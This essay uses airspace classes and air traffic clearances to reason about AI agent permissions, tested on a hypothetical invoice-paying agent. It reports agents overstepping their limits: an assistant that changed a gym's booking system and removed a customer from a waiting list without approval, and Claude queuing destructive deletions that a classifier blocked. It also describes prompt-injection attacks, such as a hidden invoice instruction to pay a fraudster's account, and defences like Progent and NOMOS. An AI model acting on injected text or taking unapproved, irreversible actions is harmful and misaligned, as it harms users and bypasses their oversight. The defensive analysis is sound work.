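# Controlled and Advisory Airspace as a Model for AI Agent Permissions

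## How airspace is divided, and what an AI agent's permissions are

Air traffic control is a ground-based service that works to prevent collisions and keep traffic moving. Each country divides its airspace into classes lettered A to G, under standards that countries agree on through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The class determines what a pilot must ask for before flying there and what help the pilot can expect. In some classes, a flight needs a controller's authorisation, called a clearance, before it may proceed. In others, the pilot receives information or advice, sometimes only on request, and decides what to do with it.

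An AI agent is a language model and the software that runs it in a loop so that it can carry out a task using other computer systems. Whoever deploys one has to decide which actions need someone's approval first, which can go ahead with a warning, and which need neither. Aviation has had written international rules for its version of this problem since the 1940s. The popular summary of those rules, that controllers decide in controlled airspace and pilots decide in open airspace, is wrong, so a permission scheme based on it would not match how aviation works.

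### Seven classes and two kinds of flight

Aircraft fly under one of two sets of rules. Under visual flight rules (VFR), the pilot avoids other aircraft by looking out of the window, so needs good visibility and some distance from cloud. Under instrument flight rules (IFR), the pilot flies by instruments, usually along a route filed in advance, and may enter cloud. Airliners nearly always fly IFR, while weekend pilots in light aircraft mostly fly VFR.

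ICAO's *Annex 11* sets the international standard for air traffic services provided from the ground. When ICAO's governing council adopted it in 1950, it chose the title *Air Traffic Services* over *Air Traffic Control* to make clear that control was only one of the services covered. The most a controller can provide is separation, which means keeping aircraft at least a set distance or height apart. According to *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* in the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, controllers assign different altitudes or flight paths, or put an interval of time or distance between aircraft on the same or crossing courses. With radar, they normally keep two aircraft at the same altitude at least 3 miles apart within 40 miles of the antenna, and at least 5 miles apart beyond that.

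Traffic information is a weaker service. The controller tells the pilot that another aircraft is near, and the pilot decides what to do. If the controller also suggests a manoeuvre, ICAO calls this traffic avoidance advice. Flight information service is more general and covers anything useful for a safe and efficient flight, such as weather or the state of an airfield. Air traffic advisory service lies between control and information. It is meant to separate IFR flights from one another, but only "in so far as practical", and the pilots remain responsible for avoiding each other.

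The table below condenses the UK's legal version of the airspace classes, which the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes as *Appendix IV ATS Airspace Classes*. The UK version closely follows ICAO's, except for the radio rules.

| Class | Who may fly | Separation from | Service | Continuous two-way radio | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | IFR only | All aircraft | Control | Yes | Yes |
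| B | IFR and VFR | All aircraft | Control | Yes | Yes |
| C | IFR | IFR and VFR | Control | Yes | Yes |
| C | VFR | IFR only | Control, for separation from IFR; traffic information on other VFR flights | Yes | Yes |
| D | IFR | IFR only | Control; traffic information on VFR flights | Yes | Yes |
| D | VFR | No one | Control; traffic information on all other flights | Yes | Yes |
| E | IFR | IFR only | Control; traffic information on VFR flights as far as practical | Yes | Yes |
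| E | VFR | No one | Traffic information as far as practical | No | No |
| F | IFR | IFR only, as far as practical | Advisory service; flight information on request | No, but voice contact is compulsory for flights using the advisory service | No |
| F | VFR | No one | Flight information on request | No | No |
| G | IFR | No one | Flight information on request | No, but the aircraft must have a radio | No |
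| G | VFR | No one | Flight information on request | No | No |

Some local zones in classes E to G add their own radio requirement. *Classification of Airspace*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, reproduces the ICAO table. Under that table, IFR flights need continuous two-way radio even in classes F and G, so UK law is less strict.

ICAO's term "controlled airspace" covers classes A to E, but a light aircraft flying VFR in class E needs neither a clearance nor a radio. The controllers may not know it is there. They separate IFR flights from one another, and if an IFR pilot meets the light aircraft, the two pilots share responsibility for avoiding a collision, as SKYbrary notes.

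In class D airspace, which often surrounds a smaller airport with a control tower, the same aircraft's pilot must obtain a clearance and stay in radio contact. The controller tells the pilot about every other known flight nearby and gives avoidance advice on request, but does not keep the aircraft separated from other traffic. The clearance requirement lets the controller know who is in the zone and tell everyone else.

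In UK law, the CAA's *Article 2 Definitions* defines controlled airspace as airspace where control service is provided according to its class, and a controlled flight as any flight subject to a clearance. The light aircraft in class E is therefore an uncontrolled flight in controlled airspace.

Advisory service in the strict sense is provided only in class F airspace, and only to participating IFR flights. ICAO normally regards it as a temporary measure, and the United States does not use class F. Class G, where much low-level light flying takes place, is not officially advisory airspace. Pilots there get flight information on request and may hear nothing if they don't ask.

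The full table also has a column for speed. Below 10,000 feet, a limit of 250 knots applies to VFR flights in class C and to all flights in classes D to G. These are exactly the flights that may meet another aircraft without a controller reliably keeping the two apart.

Countries choose from these classes to suit their traffic, and they must notify ICAO where their rules depart from its standards. The United States departs from them significantly by letting VFR pilots enter class C or D airspace once they have established two-way radio contact with the controller, without an explicit clearance.

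### Two meanings of "clearance"

ICAO defines an air traffic control clearance as an authorisation to proceed only "under conditions specified by an air traffic control unit". The FAA's definition adds that the authorisation is "for the purpose of preventing collision between known aircraft", and eCFR's *§ 170.3 Definitions*, from the US federal regulations, contains the same clause. ICAO states the purpose in its definition of control service as a whole, which includes both preventing collisions and maintaining an orderly flow of traffic.

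A controller clears a flight only against "known" traffic, which may not include the light aircraft in class E.

A clearance normally states how far the aircraft may fly (often to the destination airport), its route and its altitude, and includes holding instructions if the controller expects a delay. It may differ from what the pilot requested, and the controller can amend it during the flight, in which case the latest version applies. The pilot reads back altitudes, headings and runways so that either side can catch a number the other misheard.

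The pilot in command remains the final authority on the operation of the aircraft, and may refuse a clearance or ask for a different one. The FAA stresses that a clearance does not authorise a pilot to break a rule or fly unsafely. Once pilots accept a clearance, they must follow it until the controller amends it, though an emergency or an alarm from the on-board collision-avoidance system can justify deviating. They must report any such deviation as soon as possible. Controllers consider whether a flight fits the traffic, but do not judge whether the journey is a good idea.

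Many people who work on software permissions will first think of a security clearance, which belongs to a person. InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, quotes a 2016 US State Department explanation of a clearance as eligibility for access to classified information, which the government grants only after a background investigation into such things as loyalty, honesty and discretion. Software can then compare the person's standing clearance with the label on a document. In this arrangement, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its glossary entry *mandatory access control (MAC)*, a central authority makes the access decisions. The owner of a file can neither decide who holds a top-secret clearance nor relabel the file from top secret to secret.

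In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, gave the scheme a mathematical form in work sponsored by the US Air Force. Course notes from Rutgers explain that documents and people each get a level on a single scale (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret, Top Secret), and the rules prevent information from flowing to a lower level. Unlike airspace classes, the scheme is meant to protect confidentiality rather than prevent collisions.

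A security clearance stays in force from day to day, and checking its level does not take into account what the holder plans to do next or who else is at work. An air traffic clearance covers one movement and depends on what else is in the way, so the same pilot in the same aircraft may be cleared at ten o'clock and told to wait at five past. For an AI agent, a clearance in the aviation sense authorises a specific action in advance under stated conditions. Giving an agent free access to a database because somebody has vetted it is a clearance in the security sense.

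### What an agent is and how it acts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, and the agent acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats the process. A chatbot that answers a single question has no such loop, and neither does a program that uses a model at one fixed step of a procedure. The framework also cautions that saying an agent "plans" only describes output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and implies nothing about understanding or intent.

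The model itself only produces text. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, turns some of that text into actions. If the task requires reading a file, for example, the model outputs a short structured request that includes the name of the file-reading tool and the details the tool needs, such as the file's name. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model processes on the next turn of the loop. A tool call is one such action on an outside system. Reading a calendar entry and wiring £50,000 both take a tool call, and the two requests look much alike in form, so somebody has to decide which one should be paused before it runs.

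Most outside systems require proof of who is calling. The harness supplies a credential, such as a password, key or digital token, that ties the call to an account. The account's rights limit what the call can do. An agent whose token only permits reading a mailbox cannot send mail from it, whatever text the model produces. Like a security clearance, a credential stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it, but it does not require a background investigation.

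A permission prompt is closer to what a controller does. The harness stops before a tool call, shows the approver what the agent is about to do, and waits for a yes or no. The approver may be a person or another program. Many products also let the approver allow the same kind of action from then on, so one click can turn a clearance for a single action into a standing permission. Reid and colleagues call these pauses approval checkpoints and measure an agent's autonomy by how often it has to stop at one. They call an agent's combined tools, permissions and connected systems its action space.

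Different parties set these limits, and the limits may not match. The company that deploys the agent picks its tools and decides when the harness should request approval. The outside system accepts or rejects the agent's credential. If the credential is valid and the harness never requested approval, a bank will carry out a payment order that the company's approver would have refused.

A language model receives the user's instructions and the material the agent reads on the job as one stream of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which parts carry authority. A stranger who can place text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, can therefore write an instruction that the model may follow as though it came from the user. This attack is called prompt injection. The attacker needs no password, because the agent makes the resulting tool calls with valid credentials.

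Governments have begun to advise on how much access to give AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the trade publication TechInformed, it warns organisations against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems, and tells them to start with low-risk tasks. It also recommends asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since cutting back a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

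### The invoice agent

An imaginary company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An email arrives with an invoice for £8,400. The agent reads the mailbox and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details. It checks the accounting system to see whether the company ordered the goods and whether it has already paid for them. It then logs in to the supplier's customer portal and compares the invoice with the supplier's record. If everything matches, it tells the bank to pay.

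Each of these steps takes at least one tool call, and each system needs its own credential. The company decides who may use its mailbox and its accounting system. The supplier sets the rules of the portal, and the bank sets the rules for payments. Reid and colleagues treat the boundary that a connection crosses as the central variable in governing agents. They say an organisation has full control over connections inside it, can govern those to other organisations by contract or platform terms, and may have no control over what its agent encounters on the open web.

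The steps also differ in how much harm they can do. The agent can harmlessly look up the same purchase order a hundred times. But once a payment has gone out, the company cannot recover it on its own, and working through banks and lawyers is slow.

Such an agent would be ambitious by the standards of mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found two main patterns. Firms use agents internally, where a person or an automatic test can check the output, or they limit outward-facing agents to narrow, high-volume work such as turning submitted documents into structured data. Reading invoices fits the second pattern, but paying them based partly on what another firm's website shows goes well beyond it.

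Suppose the supplier sends the invoice to two addresses, and a second agent in another department picks up the other copy. At 10.02 both agents check the accounting system, find the invoice unpaid and order the payment. An air traffic controller would recognise this as a collision. Each order was sound on its own, but together they meant the invoice was paid twice. An authority that knew of both agents could have held one back.

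Now suppose there is only one agent and the invoice comes from a fraudster, who has hidden an instruction in white type on the white page. It tells any AI system that processes the document to skip the check on the portal and pay into a new account. If the injection works, the company loses £8,400 even though the payment conflicts with no other action, and an approver who checked only for such conflicts would have cleared it.

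Can permissions for agents like this one be modeled on airspace, where some classes require clearance and others provide information or advice? What has to change when the agents are software, acting at the same moment in many shared systems that no single authority runs?

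## The case for clearing every consequential action in advance

Some security engineers and government agencies want AI agents to operate like airliners in class A airspace, where every flight needs a clearance. An agent could still read and calculate freely, but a person, or a program outside the model, would have to authorise each action that is costly or hard to undo before the agent took it.

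The joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies is the most official version of this view. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to stop agents from taking high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, without prior human approval. The guidance says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also want a central program to check every request while the agent is running, whether or not a person sees the request.

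A company might give a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and review its permissions only when it first goes into service. An attacker who took over a minor tool the agent uses could inherit the agent's access, then change contracts and approve payments. The logs would look normal because a trusted agent did the work. The company would have granted standing access, as a security clearance does, when it needed something closer to an air traffic clearance, which authorizes specific actions in advance.

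In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the centre's parent agency, again recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". Within weeks, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not reverse the change. The directorate responded by advising people to have a human review and approve what agents do.

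### Why aviation moved to positive control

Under positive control, nobody may fly in a piece of airspace without approval from air traffic control, even in good weather. The United States adopted it after a collision on 30 June 1956. According to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, two airliners left Los Angeles three minutes apart that morning, TWA Flight 2 for Kansas City and United Flight 718 for Chicago. Their routes crossed over the Grand Canyon, at planned altitudes of 19,000 and 21,000 feet. Both aircraft ended up at 21,000 feet and collided at about 10.31, killing all 128 people on board.

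The Civil Aeronautics Board found that a controller in Salt Lake City had held both crews' position reports since about 10.13. Both crews reported flying at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line at 10.31. But the aircraft were in uncontrolled airspace, where controllers did not separate traffic and had no duty to warn crews, and this controller did not volunteer a warning. The board concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time. It could not establish why, though it noted that an aircraft on a steady collision course may appear motionless from the other cockpit.

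Reform came slowly. In December 1957, according to the FAA's historical chronology, the government designated all airspace from 24,000 feet up as a control area, but pilots could still fly there under visual rules in good weather. So controllers could separate only the aircraft that had filed instrument flight plans. In April 1958 an Air Force fighter hit a United airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, and in May a military trainer hit a Capital Airlines aircraft over Maryland, killing 12.

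Eight days after the Maryland collision, the Civil Aeronautics Board authorised routes between 17,000 and 35,000 feet where visual flight was illegal in any weather. The first five opened in June. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency that August, and positive control now covers US airspace above 18,000 feet.

Supporters of clearance can draw two lessons from this history. First, a controller had told TWA's crew about the United flight, but that did not prevent the collision. Second, the optional system of 1957 could not protect its users from aircraft that stayed outside it. An approval system for agents has the same weakness if some agents can reach the bank without approval.

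### One clearance, step by step

TWA 2 went through most of a clearance cycle before the collision. Its flight plan gave a route, a speed and an altitude of 19,000 feet. At 9.21 the crew asked for 21,000 feet to avoid turbulence or, failing that, "1,000 on top", which meant flying at least 1,000 feet above the cloud. The Los Angeles controller asked a colleague in Salt Lake City, who replied that the two courses crossed and "they are right together". Los Angeles refused 21,000 feet, cleared the flight for 1,000 on top, and passed on the position of United 718. A company radio operator relayed the message and the crew repeated it back.

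Controllers then followed the flight through its radio reports because long-range radar did not yet cover the route. If the airspace had been controlled, they could have made another amendment after the two reports at 10.13.

The table sets out how the same cycle could work for the invoice agent.

| Step | TWA 2 | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flight plan | Route, speed, 19,000 feet | Declared task: pay one supplier's invoice if it matches the order |
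| Request | 21,000 feet, or 1,000 feet above cloud | Tool call giving the account, amount and invoice number |
| Conflict check | Controllers compare the request with United 718's plan | A program outside the model compares the call with written policy and other pending payments |
| Clearance with limits | At least 1,000 feet above cloud | A credential that works for this payment only and expires in ten minutes |
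| Readback | Crew repeats the clearance | Agent states which invoice it will pay, to whom and how much; the approver compares this with what it meant to allow |
| Monitoring | Position reports by radio | Log of the call and of the bank's response |
| Amendment | A new altitude clearance replaces the old one | Approver changes the limit or withdraws the credential |

Much of what advance clearance requires already exists. Software can check a tool call before it runs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, and keeping comprehensive logs of what the agent then does.

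The readback is the step agent systems most clearly lack. In aviation it works only if the controller listens to what the pilot repeats. In an example from AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, a controller clears a pilot to 4,000 feet, the pilot reads back 3,000, and the controller misses the error. The pilot then descends into the path of another aircraft. Under the FAA's rules, the controller is at fault for not making sure the readback was correct. According to the wiki of IVAO, a network for flight-simulation hobbyists, a readback also helps controllers catch their own slips, because it shows whether the clearance went out as they intended.

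A permission prompt is a weaker check than an air traffic clearance because nobody has to read back what was approved. Having the agent repeat the word "approved" would add little, since computer networks rarely garble messages. Misunderstandings are more likely when a user types "pay the bill" and the model picks the wrong account, or when an approver mistakes an unusual payment for a routine one. A useful readback would describe the action in plain words to the person who set the task. The program outside the model should write that description from the actual details of the tool call, since a deceived agent may describe a fraudulent payment as the one its user wanted.

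### How Progent checks a tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it under stated conditions, and gives a fallback for blocked calls. The conditions apply to the call's arguments, the details the agent fills in, such as an amount or a recipient. A condition can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, or match a text pattern. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

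When the agent calls a tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and tests the "forbid" rules first. The first rule whose conditions match decides the outcome. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call. The check involves no language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

A language model does write the rules, however. It reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then drafts a policy that should allow only what the task needs, and it may propose changes as the agent works. The model first decides, without seeing a tool call's result, which might contain an injection, whether the call could justify a change. It reads the result and drafts a new policy only if it decides that the call could justify a change.

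A separate program called an SMT solver, which can definitively answer certain kinds of logical questions, then compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows no tool calls that the old one did not, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change expands the policy and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that no action can be added to the permitted set without approval.

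In Progent's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding those tools, and somebody has to approve the change. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

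Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. The benchmark injects instructions into the material an agent reads, then scores whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished the user's task. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed almost as many tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

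These tests assumed a careless user who approved every expansion. The first policy provided most of the protection, and with no updates, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Only 6% of proposed updates were expansions, so a person who reviewed them properly would have had few to read.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are harder to fool. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that two current models, with no added defence, resisted a standard AgentDojo attack on the banking tasks. The test used only 20 pairs of task and attack per condition and one well-known form of attack, so it shows little about what a determined fraudster could do. Still, the result means that a gate's value now depends more on rare failures than the older figures suggest.

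### The rule for the invoice

In Progent's notation, with an invented account and invoice number, the rules for the £8,400 payment could look like this:

```
forbid make_payment
  when { not (account in [accounts on the supplier register]) },
  fallback request user inspection

allow make_payment
  when { account == "GB-4471" and amount == 8400
         and invoice == "INV-2071" },
  fallback return "Payment does not match the invoice."
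```

The first rule would stop the payment in the fraudster's hidden instruction and refer it to a person, because the new account is not on the company's register. If the agent tried to pay £84,000 to the right account, neither rule would apply and Progent would block the call by default.

The rules would not stop the double payment at 10.02. Progent's conditions can refer only to the arguments of the current call, so they cannot account for a payment that a second agent is about to make. A rule that allows the first payment would also allow the second. Preventing the second payment would require an approver that handles both agents' requests and issues a permission that only one of them can use.

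The problem is harder when the user types only "pay this week's invoices", because the model that writes the first policy has no account number to put in it. If that policy leaves out payments, a later rule that allows payments to a named account expands it, so someone reviews the change. But if the first policy allows payments to any account, a later rule that allows only the fraudster's account narrows it, so Progent would apply the change automatically. A company can close this gap by writing the "forbid" rule itself, as a fixed policy that Progent applies before the generated one.

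In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found this weakness when they reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B. They compared Progent with their own system, NOMOS, which turns an organisation's written policy into fixed rules before the agent starts work.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
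|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The suite has only 16 user tasks, so the gap between the two defences in the last column could be chance. The sixteen attacks that got past Progent are more informative. Twelve came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. The other four were refunds, and those requests didn't name the recipient either. A policy based on the request could not restrict the account, so Progent allowed the attacker's account number.

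NOMOS allows transfers only to people the user has named or who have previously sent money to or received money from the account. It relies on tool results and the user's own messages and ignores the agent's assertions, so an injected claim that "the user has approved this transfer" has no effect. The agent can act on a confirmation only once and needs a new one for a second attempt, so these confirmations resemble air traffic clearances more closely than standing rules do.

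NOMOS also refuses some legitimate payments. In one of the bill tasks, the correct account number appeared only in the bill itself, so NOMOS blocked the legitimate payment along with the fraudulent one. *aiAuthZ* used a similar list of known payees. With no attack, the share of tasks its agents completed fell from 100% to 80% because the list blocked one genuine first payment. *ActGov* (2026) makes the general point that legitimate tasks often require an agent to take the target of an action from outside material, which is also where attackers place their instructions. The invoice agent takes an account number from outside material whenever a new supplier sends a bill.

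Writing the rules also introduces errors. NOMOS uses a language model to draft them, and its checking stage repaired or rejected 37% of the drafts for an airline's policy and 13% for a retailer's. The retailer's policy required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication. In a separate test on the airline policy with all the checks switched off, eight of the fourteen rules could not work.

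### Refusal by default

The best argument for advance clearance is that it does not depend on the agent being right. Whether an agent is mistaken or deceived, it has to make a tool call before it can do any damage, and a system that refuses every call it has not authorised can stop it without working out what went wrong inside the model. If someone forgets to write a rule, the system refuses the call by default, which causes a delay instead of a loss.

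Yu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. In 183 of their 432 attack tests with NOMOS running, the agent followed the injected instructions and tried to use the attacker's account or password. NOMOS blocked every attempt. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which the software inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. In a set of 609 task-attack pairs, 18 attacks succeeded despite enforcement.

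Blocking some of an agent's actions need not reduce the number of tasks it completes. By Yu and colleagues' measure, 66.3% of the changes an unguarded agent tried to make in simulated airline customer service broke the written policy. With NOMOS in place, the figure was 2.6%, and the agent completed no fewer tasks. When NOMOS blocks a call, it returns the rule and the sentence of policy behind it, so the agent can often find a permitted way to continue.

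However, default refusal does not prevent harm from actions the approver allows. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. Even a correct rule can allow a bad action. In eight of 288 attack tests, the agent under NOMOS followed an injected instruction but paid someone already in the account's history, and the payment went through. Four of the 18 successful attacks in *Bounded Agents* worked because the policy did not cover a harmful combination of steps.

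Advance clearance works only if the approver understands what they are approving. When Shi and colleagues had a person review Progent's first policy and every expansion of it, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. This review is the closest Progent comes to a readback, since the model writes down what it infers the task requires and a person can correct it. But the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject a malicious address. A clerk with a long queue of requests may be less careful.

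An approver can recognise a danger and still let it through, as happened with TWA 2. The Los Angeles controller refused the flight 21,000 feet because of United 718, then cleared it to stay at least 1,000 feet above the cloud. That clearance set no maximum height, so it permitted the altitude the controller had just refused. The crew repeated the clearance back, and under the rules of the time the pilots were now responsible for avoiding each other. Someone who approves "pay the supplier £8,400" without checking the account number can make the same kind of mistake.

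## The case for advice and supervision instead of clearance

Other engineers would let an agent act without asking, as long as it works within limits set beforehand, learns what other agents are doing, and is watched by someone who can correct or stop it. Similarly, a pilot outside controlled airspace chooses the route and is responsible for it, while a controller passes on what the radar shows.

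Varun Raj, a cloud and AI engineering executive, argues for this approach in *Fast paths and slow paths*, a March 2026 essay for O'Reilly. He says that requiring a central program to approve every step makes a system fragile without making it safe. An agent's task may take dozens of steps, so a short delay at each one adds up. The central program will also block some harmless actions, and if it fails, every agent stops. Work queues up, and other systems waiting for the results start to malfunction. Developers then quietly bypass the checks to keep things running.

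In Raj's scheme, most actions take a "fast path" without waiting for approval. On this path, the agent may use approved data sources and tools with limited permissions, and take reversible steps. A monitoring system records everything and intervenes when the agent's behaviour drifts from the expected pattern. It can remove a tool, narrow the data the agent may search, or send the work to a person. The agent must take a "slow path" and wait for approval when an action affects outside systems or people, uses sensitive data, or uses a tool in an unfamiliar way.

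The essay contains no measurements. Its objection about delay depends on whether a person or a program does the checking. A person may take an hour to answer, but a rule checker like Progent can decide on a call without a person or a language model. The objection about failure is harder to answer, because if a checker that refuses by default crashes, every agent behind it has to stop, while agents that lose an advisory service can carry on with less help. Raj is also right about false alarms, since NOMOS blocked a genuine bill payment.

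### Supervision in practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded in February 2026 that effective oversight of agents will require new ways of monitoring them after release. The company warned that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", as quoted in *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the research.

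Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, seem to move towards supervision as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each step. They also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, though experienced users may also be setting harder tasks. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes its writer often not understanding what Claude Code wanted to do or why, getting annoyed with approving commands, and giving it blanket permission for many common ones. Requiring approval from someone who doesn't understand the command delays the work without adding any judgement.

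In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual and team users of Claude Code to approve actions one by one, unless they had chosen otherwise. The change handed most clearances to a machine rather than replacing clearance with supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a second program, a classifier, that checks tool calls before they run and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

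An incident at Anthropic shows why the company kept a check that runs before Claude acts. Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. A classifier caught the commands before they ran. A supervisor reading the log afterwards would have been too late to prevent the damage. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

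*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of agents in a computational biology laboratory, divides oversight into auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. Passi and Singh point out that agents work fast and can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade. Auditing is therefore a poor safeguard against actions that nobody can undo, and monitoring helps only if the supervisor can intervene in time.

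### Britain's four services outside controlled airspace

Aviation has detailed rules on what someone who watches and advises owes the person who decides. In Britain, the main users of class G airspace are recreational pilots, the military, emergency helicopters and drones, and pilots there mostly choose their own routes, according to the government's *Airspace modernisation*. They can fly without any service or request one of the four described in the Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Flight Information Services* (CAP 774, 2021). Under all four, the pilot remains ultimately responsible for avoiding other aircraft and the ground.

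| Service | What the controller owes | What the pilot owes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Useful information, such as weather and airfield conditions. No duty to monitor the flight, but a duty to warn on seeing a definite risk of collision | Avoids other traffic unaided. May change course or height without telling the controller |
| Traffic | Identifies the aircraft on radar and reports relevant traffic, normally any aircraft expected to pass within 3 nautical miles and 3,000 feet. Aims to do so before it comes within 5 nautical miles | Decides how to avoid the traffic. Tells the controller and waits for a response before changing height or general route |
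| Deconfliction | Reports traffic and gives a heading or height to avoid it. Aims for 5 nautical miles or 3,000 feet from unco-ordinated aircraft, and 3 nautical miles or 1,000 feet from aircraft that the same controller is serving or that controllers have co-ordinated | Gets approval before changing course or height. Tells the controller if not following the advice, and then takes over avoiding that aircraft |
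| Procedural | Assigns heights, routes and times, without needing radar, to keep participating aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically or a set distance apart horizontally | Follows the assigned route and times, and reports positions accurately. Gets approval before changing them, and tells the controller if not following the advice |

Basic and Traffic Services are open to VFR and IFR flights, but in class G only IFR flights can receive the other two services. With regulatory approval, some controllers may use a smaller vertical distance of 500 feet for co-ordinated or participating aircraft.

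Under Traffic Service, the controller uses the thresholds to decide when to tell a pilot about another aircraft, but does not promise to keep the two that far apart. Under Deconfliction Service, the controller aims for a particular gap but cannot guarantee it, because an unknown aircraft may turn or climb without warning. This is presumably why the distances are larger for unco-ordinated aircraft. Procedural Service keeps participants apart only from one another, so a pilot using it may meet an aircraft the controller does not know about.

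Controllers may also be too busy to give the full service. They must then tell the pilot what they are cutting back, why, and for how long, although CAP 774 accepts that they may not always manage this in time.

### What a pilot may refuse

The Civil Aviation Authority states that instructions to pilots outside controlled airspace are not mandatory. But a pilot who requests a service accepts its terms, and the two stronger services require pilots to tell the controller when they are not following advice. The controller may already have arranged other traffic around the pilot's expected path, so an unannounced change of course could create a new conflict. Telling the controller lets them adjust.

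A controller can also ask a pilot on Basic or Traffic Service for a short-term agreement, such as staying below a set height or inside a set area while another aircraft passes. The pilot can refuse. After agreeing, the pilot must not deviate without telling the controller and getting a response, unless safety is at risk. The controller must lift the restriction as soon as it is safe, and should not ask for more agreements than necessary.

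Controllers must not add parts of one service to another. Suppose a controller, as a favour, regularly gives radar warnings to a pilot on Basic Service. The pilot may come to expect them, and one day request Basic Service in cloud from a controller who is not watching the radar. Pilots who want more help must ask for a different service, and pilot and controller must both acknowledge the change. Controllers must still warn of a definite collision risk, because that duty is already part of Basic Service.

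Controllers are still legally responsible when they give advice. CAP 774's legal guidance says controllers owe a duty of care to crews, passengers and people on the ground. How far that duty extends depends on the airspace, the service and how foreseeable the event was. A company that runs a warning service for other firms' agents would be wise to decide in advance what it promises to notice.

### Four services for the invoice agent

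The simplest version for software is a status feed, which corresponds to Basic Service. The accounting system could publish notices that any agent can read: the bank's payment service is down until 10.30, last month's purchase orders are incomplete, or somebody is sending forged invoices in a supplier's name. The invoice agent could use these to postpone a payment or check an invoice more carefully. But nobody would monitor the agent, and the feed would not show that a second agent had picked up the same invoice.

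Traffic Service would become a warning that another agent is working on the same record. Someone has to define relevant traffic, as the CAA did with its 3 nautical miles and 3,000 feet. For invoices, relevant traffic might mean the same invoice number, or the same supplier and amount within the past month. If the definition is too broad, the agents will get constant warnings about ordinary monthly bills. The warning must also come early enough to be useful. To prevent the double payment at 10.02, the service would have to warn both agents when they opened the invoice, before either contacted the bank.

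A warning alone might not be enough. If both agents hold back, the supplier doesn't get paid, and if each expects the other to hold back, the supplier gets paid twice. A counterpart to Deconfliction Service would also suggest a solution, such as having the second agent leave this invoice and take the next one. It could decide which agent keeps the invoice by borrowing a rule from Class F airspace. Under the Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 2(27) Air traffic advisory service*, an aircraft already in advisory airspace has priority over one whose pilot wants to enter. Likewise, the agent that opened the invoice first could keep it.

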